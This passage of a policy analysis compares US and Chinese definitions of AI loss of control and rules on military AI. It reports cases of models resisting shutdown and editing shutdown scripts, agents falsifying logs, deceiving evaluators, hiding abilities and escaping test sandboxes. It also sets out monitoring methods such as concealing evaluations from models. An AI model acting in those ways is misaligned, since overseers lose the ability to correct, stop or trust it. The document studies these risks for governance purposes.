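TC260 wrote in 2024 that AI might "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness, and seek external power" (China Media Project's translation), and then compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added a sudden leap in intelligence as the start of this scenario.

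It is unclear whether an AI would have to do all of these things to count, because TC260 put them in one sentence that reads more like a story than a checklist. Copying and acquiring resources leave traces that investigators can look for. But scientists have no agreed test for self-awareness, and an AI could spread across data centres without being conscious. An American official could accept the rest of the scenario and still object that including self-awareness makes it impossible to apply.

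Chinese experts noticed a change of emphasis in version 2.0 of the framework, in which TC260 introduced its principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily, 2025). He thought the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The CAC published his commentary on its website, so the regulator was at least content with this reading.

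TC260's version 3.0 also covers misbehaviour that requires no self-awareness or wish for power. Its entry on models that depart from expected behaviour describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task. The model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, and even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The part about deceiving evaluators is close in substance to the clause in Biden's order, and TC260 published it 20 months after Trump revoked that order.

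### The Tsinghua definition

In a December 2025 glossary entry for Tsinghua CISS, the military law scholar Li Qiang found that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control", so he proposed one. Under his definition, control is lost if an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it.

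Either condition is enough to count as loss of control. The objectives condition is extremely broad, because almost any software error makes a system fail to do what people intended. The oversight condition is more useful. It can apply to a system that does everything it is told but works too fast, or in ways too hard to follow, for anyone to step in before damage occurs. Such a system would not meet Biden's description, because it does not deceive anyone, or fit TC260's 2025 scenario, because it has no goals of its own.

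Li used that scenario as a reference, but his own definition left out self-awareness, copying and the search for power. He also treated control as a matter of degree, with a diagram relating the level of control to the level of risk.

Li then suggested applying two tests from international law to AI systems by analogy. Lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays for, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question.

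The choice between the effective control and overall control tests would matter if, for example, a ministry built and ran an AI agent that attacked a foreign power station on its own initiative. Under the effective control test, the ministry could deny responsibility by arguing that it had never ordered the attack. It would have much more trouble denying responsibility under the overall control test.

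### What 失控 can mean

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, does not specify who has lost control of what. Chinese speakers use it for a car with failed brakes as readily as for a rebellious machine, and they rely on context to tell the difference. TC260 uses it in at least three ways:

- In the principle on preventing loss of control, it means AI that escapes human control and could threaten human survival.
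- In version 2.0's entry on weapons, it means dangerous knowledge that reaches extremists and terrorists.
- In version 3.0's entry on groups of robots, it means a single machine that malfunctions and could set off a chain of accidents, for example in an automated warehouse.

Version 2.0 also uses 失控 ("loss of control") in an entry about terrorists looking up information about weapons. The entry's English title starts with "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", and at the end TC260 warns that existing control systems would fail and that threats to peace would grow around the world. If someone quoted this warning and cut the title before the word "weapons", readers could mistake it for evidence that Beijing fears an AI takeover. The Chinese term for "control systems" here is 管控体系, which in this context probably means the arrangements that keep such weapons from spreading.

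TC260's 2025 entry on runaway AI has the phrase 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control") in its title and does not contain the word 失控 ("loss of control"). Anyone who counted uses of 失控 to measure Chinese concern about runaway AI would include the weapons entry and miss the clearest description of the danger.

Sheehan and Singer avoid the problem by discussing the two entries separately. Negotiators could avoid it in a treaty by stating each time who must keep control of what.

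### Recursive self-improvement

Even an AI system that obeys every instruction could help build each new generation faster than people can examine it. In 2025 TC260 expected a sudden leap in intelligence but did not explain how one might happen. Its preface to version 3.0 provides a mechanism by describing a self-accelerating trend.

The testing Biden ordered in his 2024 memorandum is narrower than TC260's concern, because it would not cover a model that sped up harmless research. Neither the Action Plan's instructions to evaluators nor Executive Order 14409 covers the subject.

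In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the original term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

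Chinese developers discuss self-improvement as a goal. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Beijing accepted self-improvement as grounds for a halt, it would be ruling out an aim Zhipu has announced.

### Four hard cases

Even simple events, such as a model resisting being switched off during a test, count as loss of control under some definitions but not others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) describes an example in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, although the testers had told it to allow the shutdown.

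TC260 clearly covers such behaviour in version 3.0, where a boxed note describes models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. The CISS definition also covers it, because the model is not doing what people intended, even if staff can still shut it down. Biden's order would cover it only if the model disguised the sabotage, because sabotaging a script in plain view deceives no one.

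A model that copies itself to a server outside its permitted environment matches one element of TC260's 2025 scenario. Read literally, the scenario also requires signs of self-awareness and a bid for power, but a cautious reader would act on the copying alone. The copying already fits Version 3.0's wording about taking outside resources without authorisation. It also fits the CISS definition, probably on both grounds, since people cannot oversee a copy they cannot find.

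Mistakes are harder to classify. An agent tidying a company's files might delete customer records because it misunderstood its instructions. The CISS definition includes this because the agent failed to do what people wanted. TC260 lists misread intentions among agents' planning faults, separately from its entry on models that break rules. Biden's clause would not cover the mistake.

Concordia AI describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile in which agents facing shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. The researchers gave agents tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and better reasoning did not reduce the misbehavior. If the agent that deleted the records then falsified its log, its developer would have evidence of the deception that Biden's order addressed.

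The last case is a model that does most of its developer's research but has not broken any rule or escaped. TC260's preface covers the trend, but the entry on unexpected behaviour does not cover the model. Under the CISS definition, humans keep control as long as the researchers can still check the work and change its direction. They might lose that ability gradually, without any single event to report.

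| Case | Order 14110 (revoked) | Framework 2.0, entry on runaway AI | Framework 3.0, entry on unexpected behaviour | CISS glossary | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists shutdown in a test | Only with deception | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Copies itself outside its permitted environment | Only with deception | Partly: one element of the scenario | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes, if it enters a system in an unintended way |
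| Deletes data by mistake | No | No | No; an agent's planning fault | Yes | No |
| Does most of its developer's research | No | No, though it might lead to a leap | No; the preface covers the trend | Only if people cannot check the work | No |

Shutdown resistance and self-copying are the most promising cases for common wording, because testers can recognise both by observation, without a theory of consciousness. But a definition limited to these would leave out the automated researcher, which TC260's preface suggests Chinese experts would want to include.

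### The test escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity exercise bypassed their restrictions and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI reviewed the incident in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese local broadcaster 青州广电, describes an agent that broke out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. The escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed are part of the same series of incidents.

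In a related incident in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed the sandbox (isolated test environment) where Britain's AI Security Institute had put it, according to The Straits Times. Beijing therefore cannot treat the problem as limited to American companies.

TC260's boxed note in version 3.0 closely fits the OpenAI case, since it includes models that broke out to raise their test scores. Whether TC260 would call this loss of control depends on the chapter. In the list of risks, the note is in the entry on unexpected behaviour, and a later entry covers agents that attack systems on their own. TC260 uses the phrase about AI leaving human control only for secondary risks to society. However, in the principles it calls for stronger prevention of 智能体行为失控 (agents' behaviour getting out of control), and the OpenAI agent would surely count.

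Biden's order would have covered a model with the abilities this agent showed, because the agent escaped its limits and misled its evaluators. Executive Order 14409 does not apply to the incident, but the voluntary September accord does, because it includes the companies' promise about unintended entry.

It is also unclear how the CISS definition applies to this agent. An agent that breaks out to get a better score is still pursuing the objective its developers set, but they also intended it to stay inside the test. Inspectors applying the definition would therefore have to consider what the developers wanted as well as what they literally asked for. Companies could make this easier by writing down the limits of each test in advance.

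None of these incidents comes close to a permanent escape. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has proposed distinguishing between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A mistaken deletion would belong near deviation, while the scenario TC260 describes, in which an AI copies itself and competes with humanity, would belong at the strict end. Officials who use "loss of control" for the whole range could agree that it had happened but disagree about whether it was an emergency.

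Thorbecke wants both countries to ease the pace of their competition and to open direct channels through which developers and scientists could tell each other what they learn about safety. Some useful exchange already happens without such channels. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July intrusion after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful.

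### Off switches, tests and research

Chinese remedies focus on keeping a person in charge of a running system. TC260 began version 2.0's principles for trustworthy AI with a call for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The CAC's May 2026 guidelines apply a similar rule to the users of agents. Human approval works well for a large payment or a factory shutdown, but a person who has to approve thousands of an agent's small steps each day will soon stop reading them.

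TC260's circuit breakers and one-click control are meant for extreme situations, when approval has failed. They work only if the model cannot interfere with them. A shutdown script stored where the model can edit it does not meet that condition, while a switch that cuts power to the chips probably does. TC260 recognised the difficulty in version 3.0, warning that unexpected behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt a system and whether safety tests are still valid.

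Version 2.0 also calls for developers to regularly test their models for a potential loss of control. The English text in the CISS glossary uses the words "will be required", but the Chinese has no word for "required". The Chinese wording is more accurate because the framework is voluntary.

American policy relies more on finding out what models will do, although CAISI's voluntary tests focus on other dangers. The Action Plan's research programme may eventually explain why models misbehave. The alignment monitoring in the September accord starts during training, so it would catch some problems earlier than a switch built into a finished product. The Chinese texts, however, are clearer about what engineers should do when monitoring finds a problem.

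Some models behave better when they recognise a test, which is a problem for both approaches. CAICT recommends misleading a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. It also recommends hiding sensitive tests inside ordinary tasks, to see whether the model has been concealing an ability, and monitoring the model's reasoning as well as its answers. CAICT credits all of these methods to Western groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. Chinese and American testers could therefore compare results without first agreeing on new techniques.

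Outside supervision is less developed. Anthropic has advocated independent monitors inside AI companies. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed this, although Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties. The accord's independent auditors are similar. Neither government's plans would let an outsider who finds a runaway model stop its training.

### A medium-to-low priority

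In a November 2025 report, the Chinese think tank CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It scored risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are common but not very severe. Loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and on maturity. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

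The method appears to give severity too little weight, since it ranks leaked chat records above the loss of human control. An unlikely event can deserve more attention than a common one if it would be irreversible. Giving immature technologies a lower priority is also questionable, because developers can often install safeguards more easily before a system is in wide use. CAICT's reasonable answer is that officials with limited staff should deal first with the harm already occurring.

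The ranking of loss of control also depends on how it is defined. CAICT grouped it with AI self-awareness and was right that, in this sense, it was not imminent. Under the CISS definition, control had already failed many times. In its January 2026 report, CAICT treats refusals to shut down and attempts to evade testing as current controllability problems, so it took this behaviour seriously even though it ranked the extreme scenario lower.

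Other Chinese experts were more willing than CAICT to plan for the extreme case. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, argued that China's central government should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He wanted strict criteria for using this power, to prevent abuse, and he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether a comprehensive AI law was needed. The World Internet Conference's expert committee proposed international emergency procedures that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models.

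By September 2026, TC260 was calling loss of control over AI agents a "prominent risk" (突出风险). This description is the most direct official response to CAICT's ranking, although it concerns agents' behaviour rather than self-aware AI.

Both governments accepted the risk, but neither was receptive to a slowdown. On 14 September, the day TC260 published version 3.0 with its warning about self-accelerating AI, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Trump wrote the same day that the only guardrail his country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Ten days later at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. In November,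 after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail about them.

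## Military use of AI

At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", a phrase diplomats had applied to weapons for years. But the official lists of AI risks hardly cover armed forces. Biden's Executive Order 14110 left military and intelligence AI to a separate memorandum. TC260 writes for civilian developers, under an internet regulator that does not command the Chinese army. Its cyberattack entries in Framework 3.0 mention autonomous cyber weapons but name no armed force that might use them. Both governments discuss military AI mainly in defence directives, presidential memoranda and diplomatic papers.

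These texts cover three distinct dangers. In nuclear command, an AI system might launch a weapon or mislead the people deciding whether to launch one. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that searches a valley for tanks, might pick the wrong target without a person checking its choice. Faulty AI might also start a conflict that neither government wanted, for example if a patrol ship's software mistook a fishing fleet for an attack.

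### What is in force in the United States

Alongside his October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden issued a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Several other bans protected civil liberties.

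In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly included the framework, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so a similar ban may exist in secret, but Chinese officials could not rely on it because they are not allowed to read it.

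The most important text still in force is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. This review is in addition to the testing that every weapon receives, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website.

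Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also excludes cyber systems, which he said other policies govern (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). An AI agent that the military used to hack power stations would therefore not need a review under the directive, even if it chose which stations to attack.

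In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the current rules.

The White House's recent AI policy treats military AI mainly as an advantage to secure. In the 2025 Action Plan, it urged the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep America's military pre-eminence and proposed giving them priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. In NSPM-11, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the change in policy on civil liberties grounds. The title is a little too sweeping, because NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable and requires systems that people can control. But Trump did withdraw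 a public list of forbidden uses without publishing an equally specific replacement.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

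Congress may also add limits. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. Under the bill, operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The senators still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. They assigned the weapons checks to a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

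### China's diplomatic papers

China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. It sets out its positions in papers meant for other governments. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons that warned against seeking absolute military advantage and against miscalculations that could escalate a conflict. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative has one sentence on military AI, which asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it. The arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to these themes and grouped AI with outer space and cyberspace as new fields of security.

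Qi Haotian summarises the Chinese position in a second CISS collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). China wants military AI to stay safe, reliable and under human control, and wants the United Nations to write the rules. The published evidence makes it hard to accept Qi's view that China's efforts are somewhat more "explicitly regulatory" than America's. The Pentagon's directive specifies whose approval an official must seek to build an autonomous weapon, while China's position paper sets out only what China thinks states in general should do.

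The two governments' statements conflict most openly over military advantage, which Beijing warns others not to pursue and Trump promises to secure. Their behaviour is more similar than their statements suggest. Qi points out that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese military and wants a world-class force by the middle of the century. In Qi's view, neither country is willing to look weak in this field.

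### Nuclear command and the Lima statement

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific agreement the two countries have reached about AI in war. Both governments reported it in their public accounts of the meeting, along with a call to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

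The statement is not a treaty and has no legal force. The leaders did not arrange for anyone to inspect command systems or respond to a breach. The statement may still matter in a crisis, because a president who handed the decision to a machine would break a public promise to the other side.

Trump and Xi do not appear to have reaffirmed the statement together. Xi's September 2026 phrase about human control was about AI in general and covers nuclear weapons only by implication. Congress separately made it US policy, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS who does not speak for the Chinese government, still called the Lima consensus a "solid foundation" in June 2026.

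Sun, writing in Xiao and colleagues, wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and wants it extended to other strategic weapons. The principle would then cover more countries and weapons, but the meaning of "control over the decision" would still be unsettled.

Early-warning software could mistake a satellite launch for an incoming missile and leave a president ten minutes to respond. If the president ordered a strike, the Lima rule would be satisfied because a person made the decision. Biden's framework of barred uses went further because it also covered the actions that inform a decision, although a human analyst who simply trusted the software might have met even that requirement. The Senate draft covers only the decision itself and omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

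Qi sees this as the hardest part of the problem because AI is spread across many points in a system of people and machines, not just the launch button. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps, assessing the risk at each one and looking for limits that both sides could accept. Under his method, officials could allow AI to schedule missile maintenance but forbid it to confirm that an attack was under way. The two sides would have to describe parts of their command systems to each other, which Sun expects to be very difficult while trust is so low.

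### Weapons that choose their targets

China has defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that almost no army would want one. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2022, it gave such a weapon five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills without regard to conditions or targets;
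- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon with a working off switch, no matter how many targets it selects without human help. China also described acceptable autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war.

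The American definition depends only on whether a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. It covers far more weapons than the Chinese definition, but US policy requires a review of those weapons rather than banning them.

| Invented weapon | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a tank its operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Acceptable, if people can suspend it |
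| Drone that selects tanks itself and has a recall button | Autonomous; senior review unless exempt | Acceptable, if it obeys the laws of war |
| Drone that selects only tanks and cannot be recalled | Autonomous; senior review unless exempt | Fits neither description |
| Drone that attacks anyone, cannot be recalled and learns in unexpected ways | Autonomous; its use would break the laws of war | Unacceptable |

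The drone in the third row would most need a shared rule. Such a weapon is plausible because an enemy can jam the radio link that a recall button depends on. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had deployed a drone of roughly this kind, the V2U, in February 2025. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off its operator.

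Both sides consider it important to be able to stop a weapon. The Senate draft would require a way to do so, and China treats the lack of one as a mark of an unacceptable system. Requiring every autonomous weapon to accept a stop order would go beyond what either government has promised the other, and testers could check compliance on a test range. It would be harder to agree on what a weapon should do when jamming blocks the order.

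"Human judgment" would be much harder to check. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. A commander chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers each tank the swarm then hunts down on its own.

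### Accidental escalation

Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for hostile intent. If an unmanned Chinese boat rammed an American destroyer, the captain would have seconds to decide whether it was a malfunction or an attack. The boat's logs might show which it was, but China would hold them, and the US government would have reason to doubt any copy it received.

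In its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the United States asked for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. China raised a similar concern about miscalculation in its 2021 paper. Neither government has said what would count as a warning sign. The Senate draft comes closest, since it would have the Pentagon record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but only for American use. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry such reports if they let it cover military systems.

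Keeping a person in charge helps less on the battlefield than it does with a launch decision. Qi argues that combat at machine speed could outpace commanders or "seduce" them into escalating. An officer who approves each strike on the advice of faulty software will also approve its mistakes.

Qi also describes how AI could lead to nuclear war without any malfunction. If AI became very good at finding hidden missile launchers and submarines, the weaker side might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. Better testing would not remove that fear, because a more reliable search system would increase the pressure.

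### Three summits on military AI

Since 2023, governments have held three summits on responsible AI in the military domain. None of the outcome documents is binding.

| Summit | Outcome document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

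American and Chinese support declined over successive summits, even as the two countries' civilian documents came to share more concerns about cyberattacks and runaway agents. China has also stayed out of the American Political Declaration. Yet Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima only two months after China declined the Seoul document, so refusing a summit document is poor evidence that China rejects every principle in it. China prefers rules made at the United Nations and may have objected to the forum as much as to the content. The American refusal in 2026 is easier to connect with domestic policy, since the administration was already pressing for faster military adoption of AI.

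### Rules on use and conditions on models

Officially, the United States and China agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that people should stay in control of other weapons. Both principles concern how armed forces use AI, whereas a training halt requires a condition that testers can check for in a model while its developer is still building it.

A weapon can be capable of far more autonomy than its users allow, as the Altius drone shows. The American company Anduril has marketed the drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but Just Security reports that in practice an operator has had to approve each attack. If a commander dropped that requirement, the drone would become an autonomous weapon with no change to its software. Similarly, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over whether the military could use Claude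 in fully autonomous weapons. Testing Claude could not have settled the dispute, which was about permission to use an existing model.

Verifying the Lima promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons would require inspecting nuclear command posts, which neither government is likely to allow. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from visiting a data centre, because the same general-purpose model could later summarise supply reports or advise on a missile launch. A model could also become extremely dangerous during training even if both armed forces kept all their promises about human control.

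CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, instead of considering only the drone that delivers the explosive. The rules would then apply more directly to the AI, but they would still identify a weapon by what the software does.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, comes closest to setting a condition that models themselves must meet. It defines "steerability" as the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues set objectives. A model could lack that property before any military use, and Chinese experts worried about loss of control would recognise the problem. But the condition is only a purchasing rule, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of steerability.

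Trump wants national security staff to have the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and he told agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system they depend on. A halt on training new models would let agencies keep using their existing models but stop them from getting better ones. The Pentagon would have a strong reason to oppose a halt unless the Chinese military demonstrably faced the same limit.

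## What document studies and government talks show

Official texts can show that two governments worry about the same danger, but not how much that worry affects what they do. Researchers who compared large sets of American and Chinese documents found moderate agreement on catastrophic risks. The dangers that the two governments choose to raise with each other are further evidence of where their concerns overlap. In their talks, they have described only one of these risks, the use of AI in nuclear decisions, in words precise enough to compare.

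### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government texts, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models, and they read them in the original languages. They excluded state and city policies. They also excluded international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country was telling people at home. A government has less reason to please a rival in a domestic regulation than in a summit statement, so excluding declarations makes the findings better evidence of real concern.

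The team read each document line by line and marked passages about eight kinds of risk and ways of governing AI, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers then separately graded the overlap on each subject and discussed any disagreements. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding. "Moderate" meant that the two countries partly agreed but differed in important ways, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. The team did not calculate how consistently its members marked passages, so other researchers might grade some borderline cases differently.

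| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; systems that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two countries agreed most about ordinary product faults. Nearly all the catastrophic risks fall under "dangerous capabilities", a category the team added to a Georgetown University classification. This category covers CBRN weapons, hacking, mass persuasion, autonomy and self-replication, and the results within it varied widely.

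The researchers found "quite strong" overlap on CBRN weapons, although American documents discussed them more often. Chinese evaluators tended to treat them as forbidden content. In its safety tests, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on uplift, meaning how much a model could help someone make or use such weapons. A model could pass a content test by refusing to give the recipe for a nerve agent, yet still help a patient user make one by answering a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions.

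Chinese and American concerns about hacking partly overlapped. TC260 mentioned that people might use AI to write malicious software, while American officials also worried that AI could help rival states improve their cyber capabilities. On autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, the study found some Chinese concern but far more American discussion. Persuasion worried American companies but hardly appeared as a dangerous capability in the Chinese documents.

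The results depend partly on who wrote the documents. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, or 85%. Chinese government and Communist Party bodies supplied only 82 of the 241 Chinese ones, while companies supplied 115. In places, the study therefore compares the White House with Alibaba and Tencent. The researchers included companies because they help write standards and influence policy. That is reasonable, but a Tencent white paper does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

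The team also collected the documents five months before TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework, and relied heavily on the order that Trump later revoked. If researchers repeated the study now, they would probably find more about loss of control in Chinese documents and less in American ones.

A risk can easily drop out of an official document. In 2024 TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard for generative AI, then removed the reference from a later draft. TC260 mentioned such weapons again that September in its voluntary framework, so it was still willing to give advice about the danger.

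Siddiqui and colleagues compared what each side meant by a term, not just whether both sides used it. They found that agreement about a danger did not extend to remedies. Overlap was strong on only two ways of governing AI: using AI itself to improve safety, and bringing companies, officials and experts together. It was moderate on testing models and weak on "input controls", meaning restrictions on data or computing power. Governments would probably need to control computing power to enforce a halt to training.

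### Statements by leaders and experts

An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), looked at what prominent people had said. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and 生存风险 (existential risk), and followed a similar procedure in English. They favoured officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies.

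Researchers found the same ideas in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. In the United States, Representative Don Beyer argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI services, the Chinese standards committee TC260 told providers to be cautious about models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The requirements came out months before version 1.0 of the framework, so at least some Chinese standards writers were already thinking about such models.

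The study cannot show how common these views were, because Wasil and Durgin deliberately chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They described their search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. A collection of only dismissive statements could make the two countries look equally united in the opposite view. The American section also includes Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. The study is most useful as a record of what people in both countries could say publicly in 2024.

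In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and other countries agreed that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The declaration names two broad hazards, misuse and loss of control, but does not set a level at which either would require action. Governments could sign it whether they thought the danger was close or remote, because it says only that risks "may" arise.

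### The Strategic Foresight Group's four risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, made a bolder claim in *The Essential Convergence*, a report it launched in Geneva in July 2026. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, was the principal author. According to GCSP, the report finds that governments with very different political systems are converging on four extreme risks:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems;
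- help with biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale;
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control.

The article says "nobody disputes" these risks, but then calls the fourth the most debated. The third is also doubtful as a point of agreement between the United States and China. Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability, though they thought Beijing's long-standing concern with public opinion might lead it to recognize the danger. Trump's Action Plan had directed NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework. Both governments fear manipulation of their citizens, but each would probably reject the other's definition of it.

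The report also looks for agreement on which models need special scrutiny. It proposes those trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that also have abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. GCSP's article attributes a tier near 10²⁶ to TC260's framework, which is hard to reconcile with version 2.0, where the five grades are not based on computing power. For the United States, the article cites the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft.

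Other parts of the evidence have the same weakness. The article lists a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI alongside Trump's executive order under testing before release. The framework comes from a research laboratory and a safety organisation, and the order offers companies a voluntary arrangement for cyber risks. Both are signs that people in the two countries want dangerous models tested, but neither contains a promise from one state to the other. The Strategic Foresight Group is also arguing for a global compact, so it has a reason to emphasise similarities. Its list is a sensible agenda for negotiators, but it does not prove that they already agree.

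### Geneva and the talks under Biden

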